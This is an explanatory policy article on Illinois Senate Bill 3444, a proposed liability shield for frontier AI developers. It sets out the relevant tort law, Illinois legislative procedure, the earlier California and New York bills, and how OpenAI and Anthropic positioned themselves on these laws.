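# OpenAI, Anthropic and the Illinois AI liability shield bill, SB 3444

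## The liability law and Illinois procedure behind the dispute

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, proposed in 2026, would have protected developers of the most powerful AI models from lawsuits over very large disasters. OpenAI testified for it in April. Anthropic opposed it and backed a bill that called for yearly outside audits. In May, as Miller noted in *It's just a bill* (2026), OpenAI disowned the liability provision, and SB 3444 stalled in committee. Both companies supported another audit bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, as Dougherty reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

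SB 3444, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers that published certain safety documents from liability for mass-casualty or billion-dollar harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. How much victims would have lost under the bill depends on what they could claim without it.

### What a victim can already claim

If a man with no training in chemistry used an AI model to make a nerve agent and released it in a train station, the families of the dead could sue the company that built the model without any special AI statute. They would sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law on compensation for injuries. Tort law applies by default unless a statute displaces it, as the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional notes in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

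The families' most obvious claim is negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused the deaths. The duty is the easiest of these to show, at least in outline. According to an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even people who have no contract with it. To decide what was reasonable, courts consider how likely and how severe the harm was, and how burdensome further precautions would have been. The families might point to a test the company skipped, or to a weak filter on chemistry questions.

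The ordinary duty of care covers bodily injury and property damage, but extends to purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. A shop that lost a month of sales because the police closed the station would probably recover nothing.

Negligence is one of three liability standards that recur in the Illinois debate. The example of a driver who hits a pedestrian shows how they differ. The version in which the driver is speeding comes from Fathom, an organization that writes on AI policy.

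| Standard | What the injured person must show | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant failed to take reasonable care | Drives far above the speed limit at night on a winding residential road |
| Recklessness | The defendant knew of a serious risk and disregarded it | Knows the brakes are failing and takes the same road at the same speed |
| Strict liability | The defendant's activity or product caused the harm, however careful the defendant was | Drives slowly, with good brakes, and must pay anyway |

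American courts reserve strict liability for some defective products and for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and do not apply it to ordinary driving. The textbook example of an abnormally dangerous activity is blasting with explosives. The Drexel law professor Anat Lior told Munis, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026), that the defendant's state of mind typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities. For this reason, Lior thought SB 3444 set the bar very low.

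In existing law, recklessness matters mainly because it can allow a jury to award punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish the defendant. SB 3444 would have made recklessness the minimum fault required to recover any damages in a covered disaster. A developer that carelessly failed to test whether its model could help with nerve agents may be negligent. A second developer looks reckless if its staff reported that its model could help with them and it released the model without further safeguards. Under the bill, victims' families could have sued only the second developer, provided the first had met the bill's publication conditions.

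Scholars disagree about whether building frontier AI should itself count as abnormally dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University favors strict liability. Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harms of a general-purpose technology while they capture only part of its benefits. Ramakrishnan also concludes that, under current law, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

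### Whether a model is a product

The families would probably add a claim in product liability, the law on defective goods, which covers manufacturing mistakes, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Ramakrishnan explains that the usual tests for a bad design or an inadequate warning come close to testing whether the maker was careless. The common label "strict" is therefore somewhat misleading. The claim still appeals to plaintiffs because it shifts attention from the company's conduct to its product. The families could argue that a model that explains nerve agents to a novice has a defective design, if a safer design was feasible.

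That argument only works if a model is a "product", and courts have not settled whether it is. Software has long been hard to classify as a good or a service. In 2023 a California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products, but let negligence claims against them go ahead. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product.

The leading decision on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, formed an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide in February 2024. The AI Frontiers article *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* lists negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices among her claims. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026,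 so the ruling remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of a case, and an Illinois court would be free to disagree with it.

Several groups want legislatures to settle whether AI is a product. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, opens with a finding that existing product rules have produced inconsistent results for software and AI. Illinois had two bills of its own in the spring of 2026. House Bill 5044 would have classed chatbots as products and allowed strict liability for the harms they cause, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026), which testified for it. Senate Bill 2502 would have defined AI as a product. At a hearing covered in Cutinello's *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (2026), Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry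 Association objected that the technology keeps changing and responds to whatever people type into it, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment.

Product liability applies to commercial sale and distribution. Even if AI models clearly counted as products, it would not cover many harms from stolen models, models used only inside a company, or models released as free downloads. Ramakrishnan sees negligence as the remaining claim in those cases.

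### Causation, and the criminal in between

Proving that the model caused the deaths may be harder than proving that the developer was careless. The families must first show that the man would not have managed the attack without the model. The developer may have logs of his conversations if he used its own service, but if he downloaded the model and ran it on his own computer, there may be no record of which model he used.

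They must then connect the deaths to the developer's *carelessness*. If the company skipped a round of safety tests, for example, the families would need evidence that the tests would have exposed the problem and that the company would then have held the model back or added a safeguard that worked. Weil argues that claims will often fail at this step because nobody can trace the causal chain through a model's inner workings, and offers this as a reason to prefer strict liability.

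Ramakrishnan replies that courts have met this difficulty before and relaxed the rules of proof. When a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a proper warning. Judge Guido Calabresi went further in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, a 1998 federal appeals case, reasoning that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This is a good answer to the claim that negligence suits against AI developers are hopeless. It is less comforting to a family deciding whether to spend years in court, since the leeway depends on the judge and the strength of the evidence of carelessness.

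The man who released the gas is plainly liable but almost certainly cannot pay. The developer will argue that his crime, not its model, caused the deaths, and tort law gives some support to that defense. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold sellers liable for what customers do. They have held, for instance, that car dealers need not check whether a buyer has a valid license. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Few people would want the developer to pay for the theft merely because its model taught programming well.

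Using a model to make a nerve agent is different, chiefly because developers foresaw this kind of misuse. In 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would test whether their models made weapons easier to develop. At the Illinois hearing Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, testified that at least three leading companies had disclosed that their models might give meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. A company that has published such a warning will struggle to call the misuse unforeseeable. Even when misuse is foreseeable, a judge can still limit the duty of care on grounds of public policy. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has gone further, arguing that liability should attach to specific applications and never to the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible but concedes that the right extent of liability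 for misuse is unclear.

If the model had acted on its own rather than at a criminal's direction, the families would face one fewer obstacle, but they would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction, much as they already do when a product fails in a way that sound products do not. AI plaintiffs cannot yet rely on this as a rule of negligence law.

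A developer in 2026 faced a real risk of liability after a catastrophe. Most of the suits that have reached the courts concern suicides and other harms to individual users, so no lawyer could say with confidence how large that liability would be. SB 3444 would have removed most of that liability.

### How a bill moves through the Illinois Senate

A bill becomes law in Illinois if both chambers of the General Assembly pass it and the governor signs it. Most bills never reach a vote in either chamber, often for procedural reasons. Under the Senate's rules for the current term, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *SR0004*, every new bill automatically goes to a Committee on Assignments. The Senate President appoints four of its six members and the Minority Leader two, so the majority's leadership effectively decides which bills move. In even-numbered years the committee may send forward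 only budget bills and those it considers emergencies or of substantial importance to the operation of government, a test loose enough that SB 3444 got through.

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed the bill on February 4, 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's record of *SB3444* (2026) shows that it went to the Executive Committee on February 17 and the next day to the subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chaired. A chair chooses which bills come up for a vote, so Cunningham could decide whether his own bill got one there. But a subcommittee reports only to its parent committee, not to the full Senate.

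The April testimony on SB 3444 took place at a subject-matter hearing. At these hearings, legislators hear witnesses on a topic, often covering many bills at once, but do not vote, so testifying shows a company's position without advancing the bill. Companies and members of the public can also file witness slips, short forms that record their support or opposition.

The Senate President sets the deadline for committees to report bills to the full chamber, and can move it. For SB 3444 the deadline was first March 27, then April 24, May 15 and finally May 22. A bill that misses its final deadline goes back to the Committee on Assignments without a vote, a step called re-referral. SB 3444 was re-referred on May 22. SB 3312 (2026), which would have put safety duties on frontier developers and contained no liability shield, was re-referred the same day under the same rule, so re-referral by itself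 is poor evidence of what senators thought of either bill.

A re-referred bill can still advance. The Committee on Assignments can send it out again, or its sponsor can force it out with a motion signed by three-fifths of the members of each party's caucus, all of whom must be sponsors of the bill. That is a very steep requirement. Unfinished bills die when the General Assembly's two-year term ends. The bill-tracking service LegiScan, for example, lists a bill left pending from the previous term as failed on January 7, 2025, with the note "Session Sine Die", meaning final adjournment. The next Assembly opens on January 13, 2027, the second Wednesday of the month, and reviving the shield after that would require a new bill.

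As a shortcut, legislators can also amend a bill already on file to replace its text. They did this with SB 315, which is why the law that passed has a much lower number than the bills it overtook.

### The state's record on technology

Illinois was an odd place to ask for protection from lawsuits. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or face scans, and it lets individuals sue over violations. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a class action under the act. In 2024 the legislature softened the act by limiting a person to a single recovery when a company collects their data repeatedly in the same way, but it kept the right to sue.

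In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI for therapy but allowed licensed professionals to use it for administrative and support work. Experts who spoke to Munis predicted that SB 3444 would not pass, citing this record and the weakness of the bill itself.

The Illinois Senate heard nearly four dozen AI bills at two "marathon" hearings in April 2026, according to Moore's *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (2026). Cunningham said the aim was to listen to testimony and find the best way forward. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, an industry association, warned that separate state laws would create a patchwork hard for smaller companies to follow, and that some firms might leave Illinois. Many of the bills dealt with children and chatbots, and several would have made it easier to sue. One, from the Republican senator Sue Rezin, would have made companies liable when a chatbot's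 wrong or dangerous information led to physical or financial harm. Cunningham presented SB 3444 to the same panel on the same day.

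## What OpenAI and Anthropic had asked of states before the Illinois bills

Two years before Cunningham filed SB 3444, California began debating a bill on who should be held responsible for an AI disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about that bill too, and both explained their reasons in writing.

### What SB 1047 said about liability

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote Senate Bill 1047 for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep such a model from causing or enabling a "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure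 or from serious crimes by a model acting with little supervision; or other harms of comparable gravity. SB 3444 later used the same term with different thresholds.

A developer would have had to adopt and publish a safety protocol before training a model, keep the ability to shut the model down, test it before release, and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

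Only the state's attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking these rules. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages.

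SB 1047 gave victims no private right of action, so they could not have sued over violations of the statute itself. A bereaved family could still have sued under ordinary tort law, and the bill expressly preserved existing rights and remedies. It would also have voided contract terms shifting a developer's liability under the bill to its customers.

A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The bill called these considerations "relevant but not conclusive". A thorough protocol would have given a developer a stronger defense than a thin one, but the developer could not have ended a negligence case by pointing to its protocol, whereas under SB 3444 it could have.

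### The letters of 2024

Anthropic first commented on a stricter draft of SB 1047. *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a bill that would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state government and, from 2028, required developers to get a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division.

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a long list of changes. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over the contents of its safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that a new agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the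 wrong ones. Anthropic's own protocol was less than a year old, and the first attempt to apply it to a product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

Anthropic proposed that the state make developers publish a protocol and tell the truth about it, but leave the contents to them. In exchange, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its protocol had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, even if someone else had partly caused it. Anthropic argued that a laptop maker is not responsible when a terrorist uses its laptop to plan an attack, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But a developer can train a model to refuse, so in Anthropic's view it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

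The trade had advantages for Anthropic, which would have avoided a regulator's orders in exchange for liability that might never arise. But it is hard to reconcile with the shield OpenAI later supported in Illinois, because Anthropic was willing to let a developer lose in court just for falling short of best practice.

Legislators accepted part of the list. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and made the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. The letter, signed by chief executive Dario Amodei, set out pros and cons and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

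Amodei listed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its protocol among the pros. He warned that if the law required only disclosure, companies could announce very weak precautions and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He suggested several remedies, including stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators and rules on insurance.

Amodei was more doubtful about audits. The auditors would have had to judge compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from a state agency. Amodei thought this could produce clear standards if done well, but could otherwise distract auditors from safety. The Illinois bill that Anthropic backed in 2026 gave auditors the narrower task of checking whether a developer had followed its own protocol.

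OpenAI opposed SB 1047 outright. In a letter to Wiener, also dated August 21, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the most serious risks concern national security. Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that federal agencies had the expertise on chemical and biological weapons, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same scarce specialists. Kwon also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon thought states could usefully legislate on deepfakes or bias in hiring, and could help build data centers.

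Kwon did not mention liability, so the letter is not evidence that OpenAI was seeking protection from lawsuits in 2024. The letter is weak on what would have replaced the state's rules. Kwon named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, but nothing in his description of them amounts to a safety duty on frontier developers. He said they would give congressional backing to a federal AI safety institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen the AI workforce.

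Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model. He disagreed with Kwon about the role of the states, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He did not object to the liability provisions.

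### SB 53, a law about disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for a much narrower bill. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety protocol, and to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, the period Anthropic had asked for in 2024, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Only the attorney general can seek fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

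Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute. SB 53 leaves tort claims and existing remedies unchanged. In a press release titled *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Wiener's office stressed that the law imposes no new liability for harms from AI systems.

An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the audit requirement to placate opponents, according to the Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. TechNet and two other business groups still called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

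Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, after the audit requirement had been removed. It said that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. In a letter of support quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic welcomed the shift from technical mandates to disclosure and noted that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. Anthropic therefore gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill. It also argued that without a legal minimum, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with competitors.

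OpenAI's position is less clear. The committee listed it as neither a supporter nor an opponent of the bill, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Government Technology, a trade publication, put OpenAI and Meta among the bill's "largest and most vocal opponents", while the United States Studies Centre saw "soft support" from both companies. The best evidence of what OpenAI wanted is its letter to Newsom that summer.

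### The Lehane letter

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on August 11, 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53. The subject line was *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). Lehane did not name the bill or ask for a veto. He asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with its state requirements if the developer had done either of two things:

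- signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or
- entered into a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models.

Lawyers call this deemed compliance, which means the law treats a company that meets one set of requirements as having met another. The week before, OpenAI had announced that it intended to sign the European code, and it had already committed to work with CAISI. If California had adopted the proposal as Lehane worded it, OpenAI would have met the state's requirements with little or no further effort.

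Lehane's best argument was that some tests of a frontier model require sensitive information and national security specialists, which states do not have. He also argued that overlapping rules would burden American companies while Chinese developers ignored them. He compared the danger to the California Environmental Quality Act, a 1970 law that critics blame for making housing hard to build. In its summary of the letter, OpenAI (2025) cited about 1,000 AI bills then moving through state legislatures.

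The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objected that Lehane was asking for substitution and calling it harmonization. The European code is voluntary, and CAISI's agreements, which California could not enforce, cover particular tests whose results need not be public. The objection is strong because a federal test does not give the public a safety protocol to read or protect an employee who reports a danger, though it may well make sense to leave weapons testing to federal specialists.

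The proposal also depended on companies signing a document, and Lehane did not say what should happen if a company signed and then broke its promises.

California adopted a small part of the idea. The California Legislature's final text allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's incident reporting rules only, if its standards are at least roughly as strict. A developer that chooses this alternative violates state law if it does not meet the federal standard. The European code cannot qualify.

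The governor's *SB 53 Signing Message* described this as a "compliance pathway" that would spare companies duplicate requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had not endorsed the bill, but after Newsom signed it on September 29, the company said it was pleased that California had created a path toward "harmonization with the federal government". The broader form of Lehane's request reappeared five months later in SB 3444's alternative routes to compliance.

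Lehane mentioned liability only once, when he urged California to protect smaller developers and startups from, among other things, a liability regime that would push them out of the state. He did not ask for that protection for OpenAI, and in its summary the company referred only to "compliance burdens".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents, but it set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and higher fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

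An early draft also required a yearly outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill became law, as California's legislators had done with theirs. So at the start of 2026, no state required outside audits of frontier developers, a gap the Illinois bills were meant to fill.

Anthropic was less supportive of RAISE than of SB 53. Jack Clark, a cofounder, said in June 2025 that the company had no official position and worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies. The bill was still waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's decision in October, according to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation. Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support, while continuing to call for a federal law.

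| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

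### Washington tries to stop the states

Both companies said they preferred federal rules, but Congress had neither passed any nor agreed to block state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Brookings, a Washington research institute, Congress was still deadlocked when Newsom signed SB 53, the country's first enforceable set of rules for frontier AI.

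President Donald Trump then tried to stop state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot normally preempt, or displace, state law by itself. That generally takes an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. In March 2026 the White House published a framework that urged Congress to pass a preemptive law.

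Cunningham filed SB 3444 between these two moves, when Illinois was as free to legislate as it had been a year earlier. In *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, Levy (2026) reported in June that Illinois and other states were going ahead with AI regulation.

The federal campaign made an existing difference between the companies more important. Anthropic wanted Congress to act but was willing to support state laws in the meantime. It restated that view in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), published on December 19, shortly after Trump's order. OpenAI had argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier safety to the federal government. By August 2025 it accepted that California would have some requirements and asked that federal or European commitments satisfy them.

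### Had OpenAI only "played defense"?

Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was backing SB 3444. Until then, Wired wrote, OpenAI had "largely played defense" on state legislation, opposing bills that would have made developers liable for their models' harms. Tolomia (2026) covered Wired's story for the business site Quartz in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*.

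The description fits SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill and offered California no alternative version, whereas Anthropic sent pages of amendments. The description fits 2025 less well, because by that summer OpenAI was already trying to shape state law as well as stop it. Lehane was reacting to bills that California was considering, but he proposed a rule of his own and suggested that other states copy it. He also offered to consider making OpenAI the first company to sign up to a "California Approach" built on the frameworks he had named.

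Wired's account also makes liability sound more prominent in OpenAI's objections than it was in these two letters. Kwon did not raise it, and Lehane raised it only on behalf of small companies. Letters are an incomplete record, since a company can say other things in private meetings or through trade associations, and Government Technology described heavy late-session lobbying in California. But OpenAI did not ask a state in either letter to take away claims that injured people already had, which SB 3444 would have done.

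## February 2026: what Senate Bill 3444 would have done

Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, a six-page bill, on February 4, 2026, less than two months after New York's governor signed the RAISE Act. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), lists no amendments, so the February text is the only version on file.

Much of the wording closely follows the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025. But while New York defined "critical harm" to set out what developers had to guard against, SB 3444 used almost the same definition to set out what victims could not sue them for. A broad definition therefore gave developers more duties under the New York bill but more protection under the Illinois one.

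### Who could use the shield

The shield would have protected any person or organization that had trained, or begun to train, at least one frontier model. A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations or its computing cost exceeded $100 million. PPC Land (2026), a marketing and technology news site, cited Wired's estimate that the bill would probably apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta.

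The basic test in New York's RAISE Act required a model to pass both thresholds. A commenter on the blogger Zvi's post about the act noted that a developer could avoid the law by using more than 10^26 operations but spending only $99 million, and that this would get easier as hardware became cheaper. The same developer would have qualified for the shield in Illinois. SB 3444 also set no minimum revenue, so a startup or university could have used the shield once its model passed either threshold.

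The cost threshold would have been hard to apply because the bill did not define computing cost. New York counted only the final training run, priced at average market rates for cloud computing. In Illinois, a developer could have argued that failed runs and experiments counted too, and would have had good reason to, since a higher total could have qualified it for the bill's protection.

The European Union's threshold for models that pose "systemic risk" is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. Some models covered by Europe's safety rules might therefore have fallen outside the Illinois shield, as PPC Land pointed out, though they would still have qualified if they cost enough.

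Elena Gurevich, an AI and intellectual property attorney quoted by PPC Land, objected to the bill's definition of an AI model as a "component of a system". She argued that the phrase could cover parts that are not AI, and asked who would be legally responsible if a model were merely a component. New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls a model a "system" instead. The difference probably mattered little in practice, because the thresholds would have excluded ordinary software parts and the bill attached the shield to whoever trained the model.

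The bill would not have protected a hospital or power company that used someone else's model, or a criminal who misused one. Victims could still have sued them.

### Which disasters counted

A critical harm had to involve the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to "rights in property". A frontier model also had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm in one of two ways:

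- because someone made or used a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon, or
- through conduct with no meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

For conduct without human intervention, the crime had to be one that requires intent, recklessness or negligence, or the soliciting or aiding of such a crime. The test depends only on how the law would treat a person who did the same thing, so it doesn't require deciding whether a model can intend anything.

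Several small changes separate this definition from New York's.

| | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that counts toward $1 billion | Damage to rights in money or property | Damage to rights in property |
| Fault required for the model's "crime" | Intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Intent, recklessness or ordinary negligence |
| Harm inflicted by a person who used the model | Counts only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and preventable | Counts whenever the model materially enabled it |
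| Claims under other laws | Preserved | Barred for critical harms, if the developer met the conditions |

The change in how the bill treated human attackers would rarely have decided a case, though it looks like a large expansion of the shield. If a developer could not have foreseen or prevented an attack, a negligence claim would probably fail even without the shield. The shield mattered most when the developer could have prevented the attack but carelessly failed to, and those attacks met both definitions.

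The bill did not require the deaths and injuries to occur in a single incident. If a group used one model in three separate attacks and seriously injured 40 people each time, the developer could have argued that the shield covered all three because the injuries totaled 120. The bill also did not define "serious injury", although a case could depend on whether the 100th victim's injury was serious.

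### What a developer had to do

A developer would have qualified only if it had not caused the critical harm intentionally or recklessly. It also would have had to publish a safety protocol on its website, follow that protocol before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release.

Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Munis that it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally when AI was involved. Victims would more likely have tried to prove recklessness, for example with internal warnings that managers had ignored. The bill did not specify whether victims had to prove recklessness or the developer had to disprove it. This burden of proof could have decided many cases, because most of the evidence of what a developer knew would be in its own files.

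The safety protocol had to describe how the developer assessed and reduced the risk of critical harm. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, it needed a "high-level summary" of seven things:

1. the tests the developer uses to assess the risk of foreseeable critical harms
2. the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model poses a critical risk, how it judges whether a model has reached one, and examples of what it might do then
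3. its safeguards, and how it checks whether they work
4. whether it uses outside parties to assess risks or safeguards, and how
5. its cybersecurity, including how it protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering
6. how it will watch for critical harm from models it deploys itself, and how it would respond
7. how it decides that a model presents new risks that call for further assessment

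A developer could have satisfied every item without meeting any particular standard of safety. It could have satisfied the fourth by stating that it used no outside assessors. New York's June 2025 text was stricter. It required a developer's protocol to describe reasonable protections that, if carried out, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm, and it prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. Gabriel Weil, the Touro law professor, told Munis that the Illinois conditions were "a very weak requirement" for "near total protection".

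The most demanding publication condition was the duty to follow the protocol before release. A developer would have lost the shield if it skipped a test for biological weapons risk that its protocol had promised, but not if the protocol had never promised the test. The legally safest protocol would therefore have covered all seven items and promised as little as possible.

The transparency report could be short. It had to name the model, summarize the results of the developer's assessments under its protocol, and describe what the developer had done about any risks it found.

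Developers could redact both documents where necessary to protect the security and integrity of a model, trade secrets or proprietary information. New York also allowed redactions, but required developers to keep a complete copy of the protocol and show it to state officials on request, redacted only where federal law required. SB 3444 gave no official a right to see the complete version. Victims' lawyers might have obtained it, but only after a lawsuit began.

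### The exemption for similar models

The bill would have waived the need for a new protocol and report if the developer did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between a new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. This would have spared companies from repeating the paperwork for minor updates.

To use the exemption, a developer had to compare its new model with one it had *evaluated*, so an unevaluated update could not serve as the baseline. This offered some protection against a developer making a long series of small changes, each immaterial by itself, until it had a far more dangerous model that it had never assessed.

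The bill was less clear about what counted as an evaluation. The earlier evaluation had to be "substantially similar to this Act", but the bill prescribed no method and only required developers to describe the one they used. A developer that had run a few weak tests on its last model and described them accurately could have claimed the exemption for its next model.

### Compliance through Europe, Washington or another state

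Under SB 3444, a developer could also qualify for the shield through commitments it had made elsewhere. Two of these routes closely resemble what Lehane had asked of California in August 2025. Both were open to a developer that had already "produced" a substantially similar safety protocol. That wording may matter, because the ordinary route required a developer to publish its protocol. Read literally, the two routes would have let a developer keep its protocol private.

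The European route required a developer to agree to be bound by safety and security requirements adopted under *Article 56* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, which provides for codes of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the part SB 3444 referred to. Meta is not on the list. This route would therefore have required little or no new work from most of the leading American developers.

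Because the code is voluntary, it is unclear what agreeing to be "bound" by it would mean. Protection under the bill also depended on a developer agreeing to the requirements, not on meeting them, so a company that signed the code and then ignored its safety chapter could have argued that it still qualified.

Under the federal route, a developer needed an agreement with a federal agency that would give the agency access to the developer's frontier models for research and evaluation, help it assess dangers such as cyber and biological risks, and allow the government to release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. The bill did not require the government to publish anything or the models to do well in the evaluations.

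OpenAI and Anthropic announced testing agreements in August 2024 with the federal body now called CAISI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The newer agreements let the government evaluate models before and after public release, CIO Dive reported. Whether any of these agreements would have satisfied SB 3444 depends on their terms, especially those about publication.

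A developer that used the federal route would have had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that its agreement met the requirements. The only violation expressly named in SB 3444 was making a materially false or misleading statement in that certification or omitting an important fact from it, and the bill set no penalty for doing so.

The drafting of these two routes created a more serious problem. A developer that used either one was "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)". That subsection contains both the publication requirements and the condition that the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Read literally, the bill would have protected a reckless developer as long as it had a protocol and a suitable federal agreement.

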